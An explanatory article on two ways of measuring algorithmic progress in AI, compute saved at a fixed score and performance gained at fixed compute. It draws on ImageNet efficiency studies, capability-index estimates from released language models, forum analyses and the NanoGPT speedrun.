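# Two measures of algorithmic progress: compute saved at a fixed score and performance gained at fixed compute

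## What the two measures are

Developers improve AI models by using more computation for training, supplying more or better data, and finding better training methods. Researchers call improvement in the methods *algorithmic progress*. It includes new network architectures, better rules for adjusting a model as it learns, and better ways of dividing computation between the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it. Researchers can measure an improvement by how much less computation the new method needs to reach the same score, or by how much it raises the score with the same computation. The two measures have different units and can diverge.

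One graph can show both measures. Its horizontal axis is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Because the numbers are so large and grow so quickly, the axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. The vertical axis is *performance*, the value of some stated metric, with better results higher up.

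Every training method has a *scaling curve* on this graph, which shows the best performance the method reaches at each level of training compute. A developer who uses a lot of compute badly, for instance on a huge model that reads too little text, can land well below the curve. When a new method improves on an old one, called the *reference method*, the new curve lies above the old one and to its left. The *compute saving* is the horizontal distance between the curves, which is the old method's compute divided by the new method's compute at the same score. The *performance gain* is the vertical distance, which is the new method's score minus the old method's score at the same compute. The saving is a multiple ("ten times less") because distance along the logarithmic compute axis represents a ratio. The gain is in the metric's units.

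In an invented example, an old method scores 50 on a test at 10²² FLOP and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A new method scores 55 at 10²² FLOP and improves at the same rate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's score | New method's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 45 | 50 |
| 10²² | 50 | 55 |
| 10²³ | 55 | 60 |

At 10²² FLOP, the new method scores 55 and the old one scores 50, so the performance gain is 5 points. The compute saving is the ratio of the budgets the two methods need to reach the same score, called the *target level*. For a target level of 55, the new method needs 10²² FLOP and the old one needs 10²³, so the saving is tenfold. The two measures are linked by the *slope*, which is how much performance rises for a given multiplication of compute. Here the slope is 5 points per tenfold increase, so shifting the old curve left by a factor of ten in compute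 gives the same curve as shifting it up by 5 points.

In the example, every row of the table gives the same 5 points and every target level gives the same factor of ten, because the curves are straight and parallel. Real scaling curves are often neither. Some bend, so that one more point takes far more compute at the top than at the bottom. Some new methods have steeper curves than the methods they replace, so their lead widens with scale. When do the horizontal and vertical distances lead to the same judgement of a new method, and which is the right one to use for a given question when they don't?

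Much of the evidence concerns two designs for language models. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what it has read. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on the tokens before it, and during training it processes every position in a passage at once. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and found that the Transformer's curve was steeper.

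### Performance and loss

The vertical axis can show accuracy on a set of exam questions, an Elo rating (a score computed from head-to-head results, as in chess), or a capability index that combines many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built such an index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by fitting a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which placed every model on one scale. On that scale, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The difference of about one unit reflects both better methods and any difference in training compute, so it is not a performance gain in the strict sense, which requires training compute to be held fixed.

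Researchers who study scaling mostly measure performance by the *loss*, a language model's average error in predicting the next token. To compute it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over a text. The result is in units called *nats*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 nats. Lower loss is better, so on a graph of loss the better curve is the lower one, and a performance gain appears as a drop.

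Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute brings the loss to zero. The lowest possible loss is the *irreducible loss*, and the rest is the *reducible loss*. The irreducible loss depends on the data, not the training method, and researchers have to estimate it. Gundlach and colleagues settled on 1.9 nats for their dataset and list earlier estimates, on various collections of text, from about 1.7 to 2.0. The estimate affects how large an improvement looks. If the irreducible loss is 1.9, a fall in loss from 2.4 to 2.3 cuts the total loss by about 4 percent but the reducible loss by 20 percent.

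Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which splits the reducible loss into two parts:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss and E the irreducible loss. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the data grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the same compute budget allows many combinations of model size and data. The scaling curve consists of the combinations with the lowest loss at each budget.

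### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual name in the literature for the compute saving is the *compute-equivalent gain*, a slightly unfortunate one, since "gain" suggests the vertical distance. It comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. One technique might raise accuracy on a mathematics test and another on factual questions, and points on one test do not translate into points on the other. So they converted each improvement into compute:

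1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same compute C and with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Steps 1 and 2 of the recipe give the performance gain, p* minus p, and steps 3 and 4 convert it into a compute saving. In the invented example, C is 10²², p is 50, p* is 55 and C′ is 10²³, so the performance gain is 5 and the compute saving is tenfold. Step 3 needs the old method's scaling curve, so the saving depends on which family of models the curve comes from, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

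Gundlach and colleagues extend the idea from a single number to a function f, defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The calculation starts on the old curve and moves left to the new one, whereas the four-step recipe starts on the new curve and moves right to the old. In the example, the old method scores 50 at 10²² FLOP and the new method reaches 50 at 10²¹, so the factor is again ten, though the target score is now 50 instead of 55. The starting point makes no difference when the lines are parallel, but it matters when f changes with C. A new method whose f changes with C is *scale-dependent*, and its compute-equivalent gain is incomplete unless the compute level is stated.

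### Effective compute

A model's *effective compute* is its actual training compute multiplied by the compute saving of its method relative to a reference method. In the example, the new method's model used 10²² FLOP, but its effective compute relative to the old method is 10²³ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to score 55. In a 2020 post, OpenAI compared this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, except that compute gains value over time, so a fixed amount accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

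Effective compute is appealing because it combines bigger budgets and better methods in one figure. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold saving they had measured in image recognition over the same years, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, with good reason, since it applies a saving from one image task at one fixed score to systems that play games and process language.

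Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate effective compute from "effective" parameters and "effective" data, treating better methods as equivalent to a larger model and dataset. Because compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data, a method that makes a model behave as if it had twice the parameters and twice the data quadruples its effective compute.

Economic models often simplify this to one formula, in which capability equals the quality of the algorithms times training compute. Economists then estimate growth in the quality of the algorithms as the growth in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as they estimate productivity growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents this formula as the conventional one but rejects it on the ground that progress so far has favoured large training runs.

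Effective compute can also mislead for a reason unrelated to slopes. In a 2026 explainer for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho points to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a laboratory has never trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation lets it reach its existing scores with less compute, so the saving is real. But distillation depends on a model that already exists, and it doesn't raise the score the laboratory can reach with 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying 10²⁵ by the saving would therefore overstate the laboratory's capability.

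### Why researchers came to count compute

Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, set the convention with an analogy to sorting. Computer scientists compare sorting algorithms by how many operations each needs as the list grows, since every correct algorithm produces the same sorted list. Deep learning has no such perfect answer and no clean measure of how hard a problem is. Researchers had instead reported progress as new records, such as one more percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and had usually ignored the compute used. A record could therefore reflect either a better method or more compute, and the records came in units that no one could add up.

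Their remedy was to fix the score at the level of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and measure how little compute later methods needed to match it. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute. They also wanted a measure that would capture good ideas from people with small budgets, because one based on record scores favours whoever can afford the largest run.

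Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that this convention measures only reductions in the compute needed to reach past capabilities. It leaves out the work that first made a capability possible, which they suspected was the larger part of progress. Scaling up a pre-AlexNet method until it matched AlexNet might take an astronomical amount of compute, and the resulting ratio would mean little. For such cases, they recommended studying the whole graph of performance against compute, "since it contains the entire picture".

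The field still uses the ratio. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call one method twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* measures efficiency the same way. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, also uses the ratio, because a falling compute requirement undermines any rule that applies only to training runs above a set size. Ho, Denain and colleagues name both measures but follow earlier work in defining progress by compute. The Epoch AI explainer defines what it calls software progress, which includes better data, as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, and treats the higher score at equal compute as a consequence.

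AI companies may well do the same in private. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains rest on such a calculation. In this calculation, a company uses last year's scaling curve to estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match the new model's score, then divides that by the compute the new model used. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company records a saving of about threefold. It never ran the 2025 methods at that scale, so the figure's accuracy depends on how well the old curve extrapolates to ten times the 2025 model's compute.

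## Measuring compute saved at a fixed score

To measure a compute saving, a researcher chooses a metric and a target level, finds the least training compute each method needs to reach that level, and divides the old method's figure by the new one's. The researcher then usually converts this ratio to an annual rate to compare savings over different periods. If the methods appeared T years apart and the saving is S, the annual saving is S^(1/T). For instance, a 16-fold saving over four years is twofold a year.

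A method may save a lot of compute at one target score and very little at another. The measured saving also depends on how much effort goes into each method. A researcher who tunes the new method carefully but runs the old one with its default settings will attribute the benefit of the tuning to the new method.

The compute figures can come from retraining experiments or from records of released models. A researcher can retrain both methods on the same data and measure exactly how much compute each needs to reach the target score, but only if the models are cheap enough to train again. Released models include the most capable systems, but the researcher has to accept whatever scores they got and often has to estimate their compute without the developer's figures.

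### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown ran the founding experiment and controlled most of it themselves. They set the target at 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the score their own retrained copy of AlexNet reached. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The original AlexNet paper had reported 83.0 percent, a target the retrained copy would not have met.

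They then retrained 14 later image classifiers from open-source code, mostly with the recommended settings, and noted when each first matched AlexNet's score. They counted compute only up to that point, multiplying the operations per image by the 1.28 million training images and by the number of *epochs* (complete passes through the training set). AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. It made about 22 times fewer passes, each using about half the compute, which gives the 44-fold saving.

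| Model | Compute saving over AlexNet | Epochs needed to match AlexNet | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1× | 90 | 0.77 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 8 | 2.00 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 11 | 0.57 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 24 | 0.14 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 20 | 0.14 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 4 | 0.39 |

Each model in the table held the record for a time. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training data. The ShuffleNets' savings came more from using less compute per pass. EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for their own model. Hernandez and Brown trained the other models themselves, and the largest saving among those was 25-fold.

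A 44-fold saving over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown express it as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. They compare it with the 11-fold improvement that Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density every two years, would give over the same period.

The choice of target score affects which models count as progress. VGG-11 reaches 88.6 percent when fully trained, far above AlexNet, but it needed 38 percent more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's score of 79.1 percent, so it was a step backwards at that target. Hernandez and Brown worried that the trend they found might be an accident of the level they had picked, so they repeated the comparison at 92.9 percent, the level of ResNet-50, a 2015 design. Four years later, EfficientNet matched that score with 10 times less compute, which they report as a doubling every 17 months.

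The paper calls it surprising that the two doubling times, 16 and 17 months, are so close, but the agreement is less exact than it looks. A tenfold saving in four years implies a doubling every 14 months rather than 17. The paper also gives the AlexNet period as seven years in one place and six in another, which implies a doubling time of about 15 months or 13. Two targets on one dataset are a weak test, but both suggest a doubling time a little over a year.

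A small change in the target score can affect the measured saving more than a large one. AlexNet's accuracy had reached 78.8 percent by epoch 62, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the saving would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped there. When the target is at the flat end of the old method's learning curve, the old method's total includes all the compute it spent on its last small gain in accuracy.

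Tuning affected the result just as much. Image classifiers of the time trained with a *learning rate* (the size of the adjustment a model makes at each step) that dropped tenfold every 30 epochs, and many of the newer models passed AlexNet's score at epoch 31, just after the first drop. Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate decline more smoothly for every model except AlexNet. This barely changed final accuracy but often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four, equivalent to 16 to 32 months of the trend they were measuring.

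Hernandez and Brown still think that a factor of 44 is more likely too low than too high. AlexNet's size suited the target score, which was its own, whereas most of the later models were built to do well at the end of a long run. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit the lower target, it needed 2.1 times less compute to get there. Their copy of AlexNet also started from better initial values than the original, which made the old method look more efficient than it was. Finally, the compute saving is defined by the least compute each method needs to reach the target, but an experiment only finds a budget that is enough, and more tuning might find a smaller one.

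The factor of 44 covers only the compute for the final training run, not for the automated search through many candidate designs that partly produced EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown also calculated savings in translation and game-playing, though from other researchers' published figures.

### Reading savings off released models

Retraining GPT-4 and its rivals would cost far more than any academic budget, so researchers studying large language models compare released systems instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues did this using their capability index to check their main estimate of algorithmic progress. They took a band of the index 0.3 units wide and found the first model in it whose training compute they knew or could estimate. Among later models in the same band, they kept each one that used less compute than any before it. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line to the compute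 figures over time and used its slope to calculate the annual saving in compute. They then moved the band and repeated the process.

| Band of the capability index | Annual compute saving | Models in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.1 | 5× | 12 |
| 0.9–1.2 | 3× | 11 |
| 1.2–1.5 | 400× | 9 |
| 1.3–1.6 | 300× | 7 |
| 1.4–1.7 | 10× | 12 |
| 1.7–2.0 | 40× | 10 |
| 1.8–2.1 | 20× | 8 |
| 1.9–2.2 | 10× | 9 |
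| 2.0–2.3 | 2× | 8 |
| 2.1–2.4 | 2× | 6 |

Across score bands, the median compute saving is about 10-fold a year, and the range is from 2-fold to 400-fold. Moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 cuts the estimated saving from 300-fold to 10-fold, even though the two bands overlap and share many of their models. Training methods can't have improved thirty times faster at one score than at a score 0.1 higher. A few models entering or leaving the band are enough to change the estimate this much.

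A band also only approximates a fixed score. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that, with methods unchanged, capability rises by 0.168 units whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). On that estimate, a model at the top of a band needs about six times the compute of a model at the bottom that uses the same methods, so the model at the bottom can look about six times more efficient.

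Converting noise of this size to an annual rate can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving in one month, compounded for a year, is 5¹², or about 244 million. Ho, Denain and colleagues give this example as a warning about their own method. The two companies developed their models separately, so the fivefold ratio mostly reflects the difference in efficiency between them, and the month between the releases is a poor measure of how long that difference took to develop. Short gaps also magnify other errors. If an estimate of training compute is wrong by a factor of two, the annual rate is wrong by a factor of 1.3 when the models are three years apart and 4,096 when they are one month apart.

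For these reasons, Ho, Denain and colleagues call the band method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix. They prefer a statistical model that uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute, then uses that relationship to convert rising capability into a compute saving. This gives a saving of about sixfold a year, but the estimates across the three families range from no improvement to 50-fold.

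In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Scher thinks the band method should have been preferred, because it draws on many more models than the preferred estimate, which rests on 12 Llama models. The post applies nearly the same procedure to models from 2023 to 2025, but scores them on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. Scher set a threshold at every fifth point of the index, counted any model that reached or passed it, and drew a line through the successive models that did so with the least compute.

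The median across the thresholds is a 16-fold saving a year. The headline figure of 60-fold comes from a weighted average of the slopes, with weights that Scher chose by judgement. It depends heavily on the 45-point threshold, where the fitted saving is about 30,000-fold a year. Without that threshold, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Scher describes a problem there much like the one with GPT-5 and Grok 4. The line at 45 points starts with xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI's o1 had reached that level earlier, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute and left it out. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 points and had used much less compute, according to the estimate in Scher's data.

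One commenter argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. Scher reran the analysis without either model and got 44-fold for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The median seems the safer of Scher's two figures, since no single threshold can change it much.

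Always tracking the model that used the least compute has another weakness. If compute estimates contain errors, the models that appear to have used the least will tend to be those whose compute was underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of 200-fold a year, largely because the database had mistaken entries for two models.

As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens, plus a tenth for later training). Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months later, used 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and scored higher. That is an 11-fold saving, or about 46-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length and needed about 60 million output tokens to complete the benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older one,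 so some of the compute saved in training went into generating longer outputs. A commenter argued that this is a reason to distrust the trend, because training compute no longer captures all the compute behind a result. Scher replied that the cost of running a model is usually small in absolute terms.

The two estimates ended up fairly close. Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200, and the commenter's forecast for the following year implied about 13-fold. In Epoch AI's 2026 explainer, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews both this work and the band method and settles on about 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

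### Catching up and the frontier

Scher calls this quantity *catch-up* progress. It is how quickly the compute needed to reach a score falls after the first model reaches it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models as developers keep increasing their budgets. Researchers often want to know about frontier progress but measure catch-up progress, because it can be observed in actual models.

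Suppose a company reaches some score in 2023 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a smaller company reaches it in 2025 with 10²³. The hundredfold saving describes what a follower can do two years later. Measuring the leader's own progress requires estimating how much compute the 2023 methods would need to reach the leader's 2025 score. That estimate has to be extrapolated, as Davidson suspects AI companies do in private, because nobody trains an outdated design at that scale. Scher notes that if someone had, the old method would have reached the score first, and the later, cheaper model would have been catching up with it.

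Followers also benefit from distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's language model BERT and needed about 3 percent of the compute. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold, but only because the figure for DistilBERT leaves out the compute used for BERT. Scher deliberately includes such models because future developers will also have existing models to learn from. That is reasonable for estimating how soon a capability will require little compute, but not for judging a leader that has no stronger model to copy.

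Followers also benefit from knowing that a result is possible, and often from knowing roughly how the leader achieved it. The measured saving depends, too, on how much compute the leader wasted. Scher's commenter suggested separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average would fit neither group. Better methods could instead matter more at the frontier than for followers if extra compute improves performance less and less there. Without the missing experiments, nobody can say how large the gap between the two rates is.

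### Contests with a fixed target

A contest can provide the controlled conditions that released models lack. The organisers set a target score, fix the hardware, and rank entries by how quickly they reach the target. AlgoPerf does this for the rules that adjust a model as it learns. *Accelerating neural network training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports AlgoPerf's first round, which compared entries across several training tasks. Competitors had to submit either one set of tuning ranges for all the tasks or a method with no settings to tune, so they couldn't tune by hand for each task.

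In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors race to train a language model with about 124 million parameters on a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28 nats. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Those records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

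A run can fail by missing the target loss in the third decimal place. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students lowered the record to 81.2 seconds in May 2026. On their development machine, the existing program took 1,440 training steps and 80.4 seconds to reach an average loss of 3.2794. Cutting 30 steps saved 1.6 seconds but raised the loss to 3.2832, so the faster run failed. They then made a small change to the model's attention mechanism that added 36 parameters. This slowed each step slightly but lowered the loss enough for the shorter run to meet the target, finishing in 79.8 seconds at 3.2787. They used a performance gain to save compute because the rules reward only speed. Loss also varies by about 0.0014 nats between identical runs, so they had to run each configuration ten times to distinguish improvements from random variation.

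The contest measures time, which could fall without any reduction in computation if the software used the chips better. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a member of the team that compared LSTMs with Transformers, estimates the number of operations used for each record. It finds that savings in compute account for nearly all of the speedup up to early 2026, with everything else contributing a factor of about 1.1.

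The 31-fold speedup works out to about 1.6-fold a year over the seven years since GPT-2, the period the post uses, or about 6.5-fold a year over the 22 months of the contest. The longer period makes more sense because contestants were catching up with the field. They started from a reproduction of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and METR found that most of the early records brought in techniques that researchers had already developed elsewhere. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to these imported ideas, 3.0 to adaptations and only 1.6 to ideas that began in the speedrun.

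A cruder comparison gives a similar result. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who wrote the program the speedrun started from, as saying that the cost of matching GPT-2's performance on a set of 22 tests fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73. That is a 600-fold drop, or 2.5-fold a year. Chips became roughly ten times cheaper per operation over much of that period, so the compute needed fell about 60-fold, or 1.8-fold a year.

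These rates are close to the 1.7-fold that Hernandez and Brown found on ImageNet, and far below the 10-fold or more estimated from released language models. The speedrun and the ImageNet experiment both hold the training data fixed. Released models differ in their data, in the training they get after the main run, and in whether they learned from a stronger model, and these differences all count towards the saving. Scale may also explain part of the gap, since the speedrun's model is tiny by current standards. The speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of its tricks probably won't work on larger models.

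The record then fell much faster when *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 on 28 October 2026. The method gives the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This sixfold speedup brought the total since May 2024 to about 400-fold. It also made run time a less reliable measure of compute, because the clock includes the time spent loading data and preparing the chips. That time hardly counted in a 45-minute run but can take up a sizeable share of a 6.7-second run.

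## Measuring performance gained at fixed compute

To measure performance gained at fixed compute, a researcher fixes the amount of training compute, finds the best score each method reaches within it, and subtracts the old method's score from the new one's. Performance gains add up over time, whereas compute savings multiply, so the annual rate is the total gain divided by the number of years. For example, a gain of 1.2 points over three years is 0.4 points a year.

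Finding each method's best score takes care, because developers can divide the same amount of compute between model size and data in many ways. The balance changed after Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper, and Epoch AI counts that change as an improvement in its own right because it raised performance with no extra compute. If a researcher lets the old method use the new balance, that part of the gain disappears. Otherwise, the researcher has to find out what balance developers used at the time.

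The size of the budget matters as well, so a researcher has to state it whenever the two scaling curves may not be parallel.

### The unit of the score

A percentage on a test, the obvious unit of performance, shows almost no gain when both models score near 0% or near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

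Their capability index gets round this by placing models and tests on the same scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. The constant α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best fit the real scores. Adding the same number to every C and every D would not change the predicted scores, so they fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1.

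With those settings, the formula predicts that GPT-4, at 1.60, scores about 83 percent on WinoGrande and that GPT-5, at 2.65, scores about 93 percent. On a test with the same α but a difficulty of 2.1, they would be 26 points apart. Their gap on the index is 1.05 regardless of the test.

Smaller gains are easier to judge by comparing models that people have used. A gain of 0.4 units is about the distance from GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97), or from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to o3 (2.51). Ho, Denain and colleagues also relate the index to the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. By their fit, a gain of 0.4 units multiplies the time horizon by about 4.4. A steady yearly gain on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length, so whether progress looks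 steady depends on the unit.

A single number also doesn't show that models have different strengths. Claude models do better than the index predicts on a test of software engineering and worse on one that uses images, so a gain between two companies' models depends partly on which tests the index includes. Companies might also train with particular tests in mind. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on tests whose results the large developers publish with their scores on other tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, but random splits of the tests often produced a difference as large.

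### What counts towards the budget

Two models have equal compute budgets only if the researcher counts the same things for both. Most of the compute in the usual figure comes from *pretraining*, the long run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good answers, and for synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Running the finished model, called inference, takes compute too, and a reasoning model may use a lot of it to work through a problem before answering.

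If a researcher leaves some compute out of the newer model's budget, the performance it adds is counted as a gain at fixed compute. Distillation has this effect because the budget usually excludes the larger model's compute. Epoch AI also notes that companies publish little about the compute they use after pretraining. Its explainer compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute. gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but it is a reasoning model, so some of its advantage may come from compute used during the test.

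Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they classed as distilled from their main analysis, but they couldn't be sure that none of the rest were distilled. They think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and that many recent models were trained on undisclosed amounts of synthetic data. Including the distilled models left the estimated gain at about 0.3 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0 to 0.5. This is mildly reassuring about the distillation researchers can identify, but it doesn't show how much compute they have missed.

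The comparison controls inference compute even less tightly. When a model has several results from different test settings, Ho, Denain and colleagues take the highest. Their index therefore shows what a model can do when allowed to reason at length, and the comparison holds only training compute fixed.

### Released models with similar budgets

To estimate the gain from released models, Ho, Denain and colleagues started with a model that was at the frontier of capability when it came out. Among the later models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 (about 1.4) of a reference budget, they kept those that set a new high on the index. They then fitted a trend line to these models, and its slope gives the yearly gain. As in their fixed-score method, they needed at least three models for a fit. They repeated this for 19 reference budgets, which the table groups by size.

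| Reference budget (FLOP) | Number of estimates | Models per estimate | Gain (capability units a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.8 × 10²³ | 3 | 6–7 | 0.4–1.6 |
| 3.5 × 10²³–1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 4–7 | 0.1–0.3 |
| 2.8–8.9 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 6–10 | 0.4–0.8 |
| 1.8–2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 5–9 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 3.5–4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |

The median estimate is about 0.4 units a year. At that rate, a developer who used the same training compute every year would go from GPT-4's level to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in about a year. The individual estimates are as unstable as the fixed-score ones from the same paper. For small compute budgets, raising the reference budget from 1.1 × 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²³ cuts the estimated yearly gain from 1.6 to 0.4 units, even though the two sets of models overlap.

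Compute isn't perfectly fixed here either. The largest budget in each set can be twice the smallest, and the paper estimates that doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability. If the later models in a set used more compute, the extra compute inflates the trend. The 0.12 units is modest compared with the median gain of 0.4 units a year, and smaller than the 0.3 units by which capability can vary in the fixed-score method.

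Ho, Denain and colleagues reach similar figures in other ways. Their preferred statistical model, which takes its slope from the Llama families, gives a gain of about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. A regression of capability on compute and release date gives 0.37, but compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Taking the slope from all models with known compute gives 0.21 for frontier models. Overall, the capability of frontier models rose by about 0.55 units a year. By the preferred estimate, better methods and data account for a little over half of that rise, and larger compute budgets account for the rest.

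The performance gain is much less sensitive to the slope than the compute saving is. The paper repeats its main calculation with the slope from each Llama family in turn:

| Source of the slope | Capability units per e-fold of compute | Gain at fixed compute (units a year) | Compute saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |

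Using the Llama 3.1 slope instead of the Llama 2 slope raises the performance gain by about half and the compute saving fivefold. Researchers need the slope to convert a gain into compute saved, but they can compare two models with the same budget without it. The slope affects the gain column only because the models in the data have different budgets, which the statistical model has to adjust for.

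None of these estimates shows whether the gain grows with the compute budget. The preferred model assumes it doesn't, because it treats better methods as raising the whole curve by the same amount. Testing this would require comparing gains at very different budgets, but Ho, Denain and colleagues say they have too few frontier models at substantially different scales. Each condition they impose, such as starting from a frontier model and keeping to a narrow range of compute, leaves them with fewer models.

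Their reference budgets span a factor of about 4,000, but the 1.2 at the largest budget is weak evidence that larger budgets gain more. The highest estimate comes from the smallest budget, and each of the top two rests on three models. Scale is also confounded with time, because only recent models have budgets above 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper finds that frontier capability rose by about 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and 0.69 after that, so a large gain at the largest budgets could reflect when those models came out.

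### Budgets fixed by design

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by setting the budget themselves, provided they set the right one. In 2022 Karpathy re-created a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then used techniques from the following 33 years to cut its error rate by about 60 percent. He kept the training images and the network's size fixed, so the improved version took no longer to read a digit. But training compute rose, because the re-created original made 23 passes through the images and the improved version made 80. The 60 percent is therefore a gain at fixed data and fixed running time, not at fixed training compute.

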